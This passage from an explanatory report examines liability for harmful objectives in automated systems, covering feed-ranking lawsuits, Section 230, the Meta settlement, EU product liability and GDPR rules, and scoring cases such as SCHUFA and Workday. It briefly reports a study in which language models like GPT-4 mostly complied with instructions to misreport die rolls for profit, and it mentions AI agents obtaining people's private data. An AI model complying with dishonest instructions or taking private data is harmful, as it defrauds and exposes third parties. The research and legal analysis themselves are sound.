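Vasquez was partly responsible, because she could have braked and watching the road was her job. But people find it very hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the driving, and Uber chose to rely on one person to do so. On Chockler and Halpern's formula, several parties would probably each score 1, the maximum, but only Vasquez got a criminal record. The technical fault lay in how the car recognised and responded to people rather than in a badly chosen objective, but any company that employs someone to supervise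 a scoring system can divide the work and the blame in the same way.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how supervisors feel when a system limits what they can do. They asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. For each situation, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a supposed AI system left all six actions available, or only four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one crash.

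Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference. The participants with one action also made more accurate decisions in the first nine situations, because the AI system always left the correct action available. The restriction did not improve accuracy in any other group, so it improved safety only when the supervisor had nothing to decide.

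Participants did not shift the lost responsibility to the system's developer, whom they held similarly responsible in all four groups. (The paper's abstract reports no change in their ratings of the AI system itself, but its results show a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.) These were volunteers with a simulated drone, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. Even so, the finding should concern a lender that has a clerk approve each refusal with a single button. The clerk may reasonably feel that the decision isn't hers, while Ben may be told that a person made it.

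### Setting a goal instead of giving an order

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who tell a machine what to aim for. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, with 597 people, some reported the rolls themselves and others had to delegate the reports to a machine. A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, which about half did, and its results were very similar to those of the first.

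| How the participant made the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who cheated by writing rules had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six when the roll was a two. Those who used the dial could ask for profit and let the machine misreport the rolls. Köbis and colleagues suggest that this makes cheating morally easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

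The 15% figure needs some caution. Only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern when they relabelled the dial and when they measured how much the reports exceeded the rolls, but the order of the four methods is probably more reliable than the exact size of the gap. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents.

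People behave this way with human agents too. In an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, participants who had to share money through someone else tended to pick agents who would give the least away. However, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to a machine made people behave better in a game where players have to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. What people ask of a machine may depend a good deal on whether they gain from cheating or from cooperating.

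A manager who sets a sales system to maximise revenue has put profit ahead of everything else, but she can later say truthfully that she never told it to mislead anyone. An investigator should give this little weight, because there would probably be no order to do harm whether she was innocent or had preferred not to think about it. Her knowledge of what the system was likely to do is better evidence.

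In a third study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and they asked for cheating about as often whether the instructions were for a person or a machine. When the instructions called for outright cheating, language models such as GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied. About half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it, and newer models may refuse more often. A company that replaces its sales staff with such a system may therefore lose some employees who would have refused a manager's instructions to cheat.

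## Liability for a harmful choice of objective

A person injured by a feed or a health score must sue under a kind of claim that courts recognise, because a bad objective is not in itself grounds for a lawsuit. In common-law countries, the main ones are negligence, which concerns how carefully a company behaved, and product liability, which concerns whether what it supplied was defective. Both can cover the choice of an objective, though judges have rarely had to consider that choice directly.

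### What a safer objective would have cost

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for carelessness, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Judges often weigh these factors, though they seldom do the calculation.

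Product liability has a similar test for design. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. California also lets claimants prove a defect by showing that a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Restatement's test is close to negligence, but the court judges the product instead of the people who made it.

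Suppose the hypothetical video site has 200,000 teenage users. Its feed maximises total minutes watched, which makes 40 of them ill each year. A safer objective would give no credit for minutes that teenagers watch after 11 p.m., and would subtract points for showing one dieting video after another. Each year, this change would prevent 30 of the 40 illnesses and cost the site £600,000 in advertising revenue. If a court values each illness at £50,000, the change prevents 30 × £50,000 = £1.5 million of harm, so the site was careless to reject it. If the change prevented fewer than 12 illnesses a year, the site would win on this test.

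The two sides can also dispute what counts as a cost. Under the Restatement, courts may consider factors including production costs and the range of choice open to consumers. Adding two terms to an objective costs little. The site's main loss is advertising revenue, and the claimant can answer that some of this money came from the minutes that made her ill. The site has a better argument if teenagers enjoyed those minutes. It would have evidence of this if it had asked users which videos they were glad to have watched, rather than only counting minutes.

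The alternative may have faults of its own. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger but lost most of its opposing views, which a defendant would certainly point out. The health score is an easier case, because Obermeyer and colleagues trained a better model on the same kind of records and changed only the label. But a patient who sued would still have to prove that a place in the care programme would have kept her well.

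A claim can fail for lack of proof of causation even when the company was plainly careless. In the video site's case, the safer objective would have spared 30 of the 40 sick teenagers, so each has a 75% chance of being one of them. That meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the safer objective would have spared only 15, it would still have been worth adopting, since it would have prevented £750,000 of harm for £600,000. But each teenager's chance would fall to 37.5%, and all 40 could lose unless they had other evidence about their own cases.

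### The first jury verdict

K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms was the first American social media addiction case to reach a jury. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman, said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health.

Her lawyers had to avoid Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not the website. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court made the distinction that governed the trial. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* explains that she separated features related to publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from features such as the timing of notifications, engagement loops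 and a lack of meaningful parental controls, which it might not. The lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which continually adds posts to a feed.

After a five-week trial, the jury found in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta replied that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Meta may be right about teenagers in general, but the jury had to decide about only one person, and a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause.

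On 9 June, Kuhl refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (Insurance Journal, 2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence of harm from Meta's design features "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She also found that Meta had never adequately warned about the harm to young users, according to Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that represents Kaley.

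Both companies appealed in July. WTOP News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026) adds that YouTube argued at trial that it isn't a social media platform. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with Kaley before the trial for undisclosed sums, so the jury didn't decide whether either had been negligent. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. The verdict doesn't bind the courts that will hear them, but it gives both sides an idea of what a jury might do.

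Autoplay starts the next video, while the ranking objective determines which video that is. A jury can find autoplay negligent without examining what the ranking is supposed to maximise, and a company can remove autoplay without changing the objective. The two work together, since autoplay is harder to resist when the system has picked the next video to keep the viewer watching. But the choice of objective is closer to the content side of Kuhl's line than autoplay, because a ranking objective works by selecting content.

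### Whether Section 230 protects a ranking objective

Harm from a ranked feed may come from the combination of users' posts and the company's choice of objective. American courts disagree about how Section 230 applies. In M.P. v. Meta Platforms, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit considered a claim that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised a mass shooter. The court accepted that Facebook "directs that content to likely receptive users to maximize Facebook's profits", according to Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*. It still ruled for Meta because it considered recommending material an editorial task, even when a company automates it. The Ninth Circuit takes a similar view. The Third Circuit disagreed in Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl's death, and treated some recommendations as the platform's own conduct.

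State courts have recently been more favourable to claimants. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled unanimously that Section 230 didn't bar the state's claim that Meta had designed Instagram to exploit children's vulnerabilities. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticises the court for analysing the word "publisher" at length but ignoring "speaker", which appears next to it in the statute. A New Mexico court went further in August and held that Section 230 doesn't protect a platform's product design, algorithms or engagement features. That wording comes closest to covering a ranking objective.

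In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also described Section 230 as a defence to liability rather than an immunity from being sued, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports. A company with immunity can leave the case at the start, while one with only a defence may have to hand over documents and have its managers testify about why they chose an objective, even if it eventually wins.

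Companies also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Friend-of-the-Court Brief in Massachusetts' Social Media Addiction Lawsuit Against Instagram* (2025) compares a feed's layout to the front page of a newspaper. On this view, autoplay and endless scrolling are choices about how to present speech, and a jury can't punish them as negligent, just as courts have refused to hold a broadcaster liable for negligently showing a dangerous stunt. The argument is stronger when an editor has chosen what readers should see than when a formula promotes whatever keeps each person watching. But the formula still determines what people read, so a court that can find a company negligent for using it has some power over speech.

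Federal judge Edward Davila rejected a similar argument in August 2026, when he declined to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that he compared the feeds to a mirror of each user's apparent interests and concluded that they weren't the platforms' own speech. This reasoning could hurt claimants elsewhere. If a feed only passes on what users say and like, a company can argue that it is carrying other people's content, which Section 230 protects.

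The distinction between content and design also leads to different treatment of two harms from the same objective. A teenager who loses sleep because the feed maximises minutes watched would probably lose it whether the videos showed football or cookery, so her claim fits Kuhl's reasoning well. The fourteen-year-old who became ill after hundreds of dieting videos would not have become ill in the same way from cookery videos, so the company can argue that her complaint is really about what other people posted. Yet her case shows the fault in the objective more clearly, because the system found a subject she couldn't stop watching and supplied more of it. Section 230 may therefore give the company the most protection where its choice of objective caused the most harm.

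### The Buffalo shooting

In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' families sued several internet companies, claiming that addictive platforms had helped radicalise him. In July 2025 a state appeals court dismissed the claims by three votes to two, citing Section 230 and free speech. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* (2025) quotes the majority's main reason, that nobody could plausibly claim the gunman would have killed if he had been addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos.

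New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, but for different reasons. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes an unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion. The majority dismissed the claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan because the complaints didn't specify any addictive features. For Meta, Google, Reddit and others, it ruled that the attack was not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how they had designed their platforms. It considered the gunman's conduct "so extraordinary" that it broke any legal link between the design and the killings.

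WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) makes clear that the majority in the Buffalo shooting case did not decide whether Section 230 protected Meta, Google and the other companies in that group. The majority also limited its conclusion to cases where the platform had allegedly harmed the gunman rather than harming the claimants directly. The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* nevertheless gives the impression that the ruling kept the companies' immunity.

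Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, wrote that she had "little doubt" that a claimant could allege a sufficient link between a platform's design and young users' mental health. Goldman reports that she agreed with the three dissenters that the complaints properly alleged wrongful design of addictive products, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. The lower court had held that platforms were not products for this purpose, and the New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) listed that question among the issues in the appeal.

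Halligan feared that companies would face almost unlimited claims if a correlation between using social media and some harmful act were enough for liability. The concern is fair, because a company that knows only that some user may do something terrible has little idea what to change. The gunman had also planned the attack himself, at length. Judge Jenny Rivera, in dissent, would have let juries decide whether earlier mass shootings had put the companies on notice. The majority dismissed the claims at this stage, which also prevented the families from finding out what the companies' staff had known.

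John Elmore, a lawyer for several families, complained that under Halligan's reasoning the gunman might have a claim for his addiction while the people he shot would not. A court could well reject a murderer's claim for other reasons, but Elmore's point has some merit because a system in an open setting can harm people who never used it, and they have the weakest claims under this ruling.

### What Meta agreed to change

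Dozens of American states sued Meta over the design of Instagram and Facebook, and four of them began a trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, gave unusually direct testimony about the company's objective. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that he said Meta had put profit before safety and focused on how often and for how long people used its products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify, but the parties settled about a week into the trial.

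PPC Land (2026) calculated from the settlement documents that Meta must pay at least $12.19 billion, mostly in ten annual instalments, and at most $17.21 billion. The minimum includes $459 million for a separate dispute about user data. The extra $5.02 billion is due only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and the most profitable of them also accept comparable payments. Meta's figure of $18 billion apparently includes an award to Texas, which is not one of the 51 states and territories in the agreement.

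Over ten years, the minimum averages $1.22 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The product changes may cost Meta more than that if teenagers see fewer advertisements. The changes include the following terms for users under 18.

| Term | What Meta must do | Effect on the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Stop access after two hours unless a parent allows more. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count | None |
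| Night block | Close the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | None |
| Like counts | Hide them by default | None directly, though teenagers may react to posts differently |
| Autoplay | Offer a setting to turn it off, which parents can enforce | None |
| Sensitive subjects | Keep interrupting repeated exposure to posts on subjects such as weight and fitness | Limits what the feed shows, but not what it maximises |
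| Chronological feed | Offer a feed of accounts the teenager follows, in order of time | Replaces the ranking for those who choose it |

None of the terms that PPC Land lists changes what the default feed maximises. Teenagers who keep that feed will see less of it, but the system can still rank posts in the same way during the two hours allowed. The terms also give Meta a reason to promote long videos, because time spent watching them doesn't count towards the limit. They bar Meta from suggesting long videos when a teenager reaches the limit, but the incentive remains at other times.

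The term on repeated exposure would have helped the girl in the dieting example more than a time limit, since it addresses what the objective did to her. However, Meta says it already takes such measures, so the agreement mostly requires it to continue. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) emphasises the option of a feed without algorithmic personalisation. Meta must offer it to new teenage users within ten days and, unless they turn off the reminders, every 90 days after that. The effect will depend on how many accept, and people often keep a default, particularly one designed to hold their attention.

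Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. By its terms, the agreement sets no standard of care, and other courts can't normally use it as evidence. The states obtained money and changes without any finding about what Meta's managers knew. An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the terms and will publish summaries. This makes Meta answerable for its future compliance, but not for having chosen the objective. Individuals and school districts can still sue.

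New Mexico pursued its own case. A jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in March, and in August a court ordered the company to pay $567 million and limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. This remedy also caps viewing time.

### The German advertising case

On 17 September 2026 a German court held Meta liable for fake investment advertisements that other people had placed on Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements used a business's logo and pictures of its founder without permission. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is generally not liable for users' illegal material if it doesn't know about the material and removes it quickly after finding out. The German judges denied Meta that protection because of the control it exercised through its algorithms and advertising practices. According to Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous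 Precedent for Platform Liability*, the judges relied on an EU court judgment that platforms can lose the protection if their algorithms determine what people see and in what order.

Johnson, who writes for an American technology think tank, objects that a platform can rank an advertisement without knowing what it says. Platforms rank far more material than their staff could read, so she thinks the ruling would make them responsible for knowing about every illegal item. She adds that penalising platforms does not deter the fraudsters, and that small businesses would suffer if platforms gave up targeted advertising.

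Her first objection is good if the ruling treats ranking as proof of knowledge, but liability doesn't have to depend on whether Meta knew about a particular advertisement. If an advertising system maximises expected revenue, a click on a fraudulent offer counts as much as a click on an honest one, and the company can know this when it writes the objective. A court could then consider whether the company should have checked new financial advertisers or subtracted a penalty for the risk of fraud from expected revenue. Unlike a rule that removes protection from every platform that ranks advertisements, this negligence test would excuse a platform that had taken sensible precautions.

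### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

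Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A claimant doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design, but she might still want to, because evidence that a different objective would have protected teenagers helps to show what safety they were entitled to expect. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective.

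Two sets of rules help claimants who can't see inside a system. First, if a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The teenager could ask for the site's tests of other objectives, although this won't help her much if the site never ran any.

The second set consists of presumptions, which the company can rebut. A court must presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must presume causation if the product is defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can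 also benefit from a presumption. These rules are less generous to claimants than Hilbert's proposal, under which a court would presume a defect from foreseeable harm alone.

Under the directive, liability also depends on who chose the objective. In the invented case, the software firm supplied the ranking model as a component of the site's app. The firm and the site could each be liable for the full damage. But a component maker can avoid liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the other company's instructions. The firm can use this defence if the site told it to maximise minutes watched, but probably not if it chose that objective itself. A hospital that uses a health score is not its manufacturer, so a patient would have to sue the hospital under other rules.

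A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude this defence in some cases. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company's staff had read or what its competitors did. A manufacturer in Optum's position would struggle to use this defence, because researchers had published evidence of unequal medical spending for years.

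Companies update feeds constantly, and a substantial modification can count as placing a new product on the market. A company that gives an old feed a new objective after 9 December 2026 could therefore also bring it under the new rules. Courts will have to decide whether changing the weight given to comments is a substantial modification.

The directive's largest restriction is on the kinds of loss that people can recover. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes and data that they use even partly for professional purposes. The table applies these categories to the report's examples as if the new rules had been in force.

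| Person | Loss | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager who became ill after dieting videos | Illness | Yes, though the company may argue that the videos caused it and not the software |
| Patient whose health score cost her a place in a care programme | Worse health | Yes, if she can prove what the place would have changed |
| Ben, whom the lender refused | Money and opportunity | No |
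| Driver who paid more because of pricing software | Money | No |
| Person whose private data OpenAI's agents obtained | Privacy | No, unless the agents also destroyed or corrupted the data |

### Reform in England and Wales

The directive doesn't apply in England and Wales, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the EU's old law. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms there, published proposals on product liability in October 2026, but only legislation can change the Act.

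The 1987 Act already lets a person recover for a defective product without proving carelessness, and it counts mental as well as physical impairment as personal injury. For systems with a fixed objective, it is weaker than the directive in two main ways. It defines products as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether the Act covers software that isn't sold as part of a physical object. It also has no equivalent of the directive's presumptions, so even a claimant who gets the company's documents must still prove how the objective made the system unsafe. If a reform covered software but left the burden of proof unchanged, the teenager would have a claim but might not be able to afford to prove it.

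Like the directive, the Act does not cover a loss such as Ben's, because a refused loan is neither an injury nor damage to property.

### The case for strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The directive adopts this rule only in part, since claimants no longer have to prove fault but must still prove a defect. A stricter rule would make the video site pay whenever its feed made a teenager ill, however well the site had chosen the feed's objective.

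In the invented example, negligence and strict liability both give the site a reason to adopt the safer objective, because the change costs £600,000 and avoids £1.5 million in damages. Ten teenagers still fall ill each year after the change. The site owes them nothing under negligence, because it has taken reasonable care, but it owes them £500,000 under strict liability.

An important advantage of strict liability for fixed objectives is that a company that has to pay for all the harm has a reason to look for a better objective, even when no outsider could have proposed one. Under negligence, a court must decide which objective a reasonable company would have chosen, and the claimant must usually find the alternative, though the company knows far more about the options. Strict liability also makes the company consider whether to offer the feed to teenagers at all. If the site earns only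 £400,000 a year from them after the change, the company will stop offering them the feed, since the remaining harm costs £500,000.

But that calculation leaves out what the feed is worth to its viewers. Suppose teenagers get £300,000 worth of enjoyment and useful information from it without paying. The total benefit is then £700,000, more than the harm, yet the site will close the feed. Strict liability can therefore discourage useful systems when a company pays for all the damage but receives only part of the benefit. Small companies may also be unable to buy insurance against a risk that nobody can estimate.

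Causation would still be hard to prove under strict liability. Even if the teenager did not have to show that the site was careless, a court would need a way to tell an illness the feed caused from one she would have had anyway. A judge could also still dismiss the Buffalo claims, because the majority's reasoning concerned the link between design and murder. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger where investigators can trace the harm and the victims had no say in using the system, as with an error in medical software, than it is for a feed that is one of many influences on a person's health.

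A company that cares only about what it might have to pay will also ignore any loss that the law doesn't count as damage. Even under the strictest product liability rule, Ben's lender might owe him nothing for refusing him a loan. People in his position have to rely on laws about the decision itself, as a rejected job applicant has done in Mobley v. Workday, a discrimination case over hiring software.

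## Legal duties of those who score people automatically

Ben can't claim that a refused loan injured him, but he may have rights over how the lender reached its decision. If he lived in the European Union, most of those rights would come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to companies and public bodies that handle personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a ban that applies even if nobody objects.

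Three exceptions allow a company to automate a decision: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The company must still let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

If Ben's lender refuses every applicant above its risk limit and no employee reviews the applications, Article 22 clearly applies. The lender both built and uses the model, so it can't shift responsibility to another company. Cases are harder when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

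### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with groups of similar people, and supplies the scores to businesses. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

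The German court hearing her case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan to a consumer with a low score. On those facts, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, she could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank making the decision generally wouldn't know how the score worked, and the agency that did know wouldn't count as the decision-maker.

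SCHUFA's defence therefore fails wherever a client "draws strongly" on the score, which is the CJEU's test. The court set no percentage. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two banks, and each receives 1,000 applications from people with low scores. The first bank lends to 10 of them. The second bank's staff read payslips, telephone applicants and lend to 400. The score is very probably a decision about the first bank's applicants and probably not about the second's, although the agency did the same calculation for both. Because the agency's legal duties depend on how its clients use the score, it has good reason to ask them.

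Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender", so the bank must comply too. UnitedHealth defended Optum's health score much as SCHUFA defended its own score. European law didn't apply to that American case, but the hospital's enrolment records are the kind of evidence that the CJEU's test requires.

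The ruling still allowed credit scores, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The only candidate the German court could identify was a national law on scoring, and it seriously doubted that this law was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

The German law requires the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction, under a recognised statistical method. This requirement covers how well a score predicts, but lets the company choose what to predict. Optum's program could have met it, because past insurance claims are relevant to future costs. Under EU law, scorers should also prevent discriminatory effects, which might have caught Optum's program, but a prediction target that served everyone equally badly could still meet both requirements.

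### What an explanation must contain

In 2025 the CJEU considered how much a company must explain about its automated scoring. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

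*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, explains that a person whose credit is assessed automatically must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how much different data would have changed the result. Giving them the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

Suppose Ben's lender scores his risk at 10% and refuses anyone above 5%. The lender could tell him that it used his income, his savings and two late phone bills, and that without the late bills his risk would have been 4% and he would have got the loan. Ben could then check whether the bills were really his. This explanation is better than a formula with forty coefficients, which would tell him almost nothing.

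Ben still doesn't know why the limit is 5%, or why the lender predicts missed payments instead of whether the loan would leave him better off. The CJEU requires companies to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", and a court might decide that this includes the choice of what to predict. But the method the CJEU suggests, varying the person's data, takes the objective as given and shows Ben only what would have to be different about him to change the result.

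The judgment also weakens SCHUFA's trade-secret argument. A company that wants to keep something secret must now show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't automatically deny access whenever an explanation would compromise a trade secret. Ben might never see the weights, but a regulator or court would, and could question the lender about them.

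### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to CNIL, the French regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found two kinds of decision that Uber made with no human involvement. Uber temporarily deactivated drivers whom its systems suspected of fraud, and it deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, either temporarily or permanently. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber had also failed to tell drivers properly that software was making these decisions,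 which made the decisions harder to contest.

Customer ratings are a proxy for good service. A platform might remove drivers whose average over their last 100 trips falls below 4.6 out of 5. A driver with 90 fives and 10 ones averages exactly 4.6. If his next rating is a one and it replaces a five, his average falls to 4.56 and he loses his income. A person reading the complaints might notice that the passengers were angry about roadworks, which the average can't show.

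Uber called the fine disproportionate. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company maintains that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers suspended over suspected fraud. It is more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the law. Uber's records should be able to settle the factual dispute over permanent deactivations. Its point about brief suspensions is weaker, because a short suspension can still be fully automated, although a very short one might not affect a driver significantly.

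IO+ puts Uber's fine for automatically deactivating drivers at 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, less than half the maximum the authority could have imposed. Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* describes the fine as the maximum of 4% of annual turnover, but 4% would be about €1.78 billion, so IO+ must be right.

Engadget, citing the authority, reports that Uber had appealed by late August. Reuters notes that fines like this one often shrink or disappear after years of appeals. None of the fine goes to the drivers. The GDPR separately allows people to claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action for them.

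### Mobley v. Workday

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so Derek Mobley relied on discrimination law. Mobley is Black and over 40, and has disabilities. He applied for jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and says it rejected him between 80 and 100 times. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The discrimination laws he relied on mainly cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday was not offering the jobs he applied for.

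His lawyers argued that Workday was the employers' *agent*, meaning that the employers had handed it part of their own work. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, let this argument proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she did not consider Workday an employment agency, because it didn't recruit candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing applicants to it.

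Like the CJEU, Lin worried about a gap in liability. Without the agent theory, nobody could be liable for intentional discrimination if a vendor deliberately built discrimination into its software and the employers using it didn't know. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported the theory.

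None of this means that Workday discriminated. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the claimant's allegations would support a claim if they were true. The same applies to Lin's decision of June 2026, in which she rejected most of another attempt by Workday to have claims dismissed. She let applicants from outside California use that state's law because they allege that Workday designed, trained and ran the software there. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from Duane Morris, stresses that this "isn't a final ruling on the merits".

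Lin had earlier dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally, so the applicants rely on *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. If a program advances 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants, for example, the defendant must show that whatever the program measures is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicants can win by identifying an equally good method that has less effect on Black applicants and that the defendant refused to adopt. For age claims, federal law requires the defendant to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

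A disparate impact claim can therefore challenge the objective more directly than a claim under Article 22. One of the surviving allegations is that Workday's software uses "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which could count against people who have been ill. Someone who spent 18 months in treatment for cancer may be as good at the job as anyone. If the applicants prove the allegation, Workday may have to explain why a gap predicts poor work.

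Workday's answer resembles SCHUFA's. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". That claim would mean little if customers' records showed that recruiters seldom interview anyone the software ranks low. Workday also says that its software uses only qualifications, not traits such as race and age. That may be true, but Optum's program disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

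An employer can also defeat an applicant's discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions that show this.

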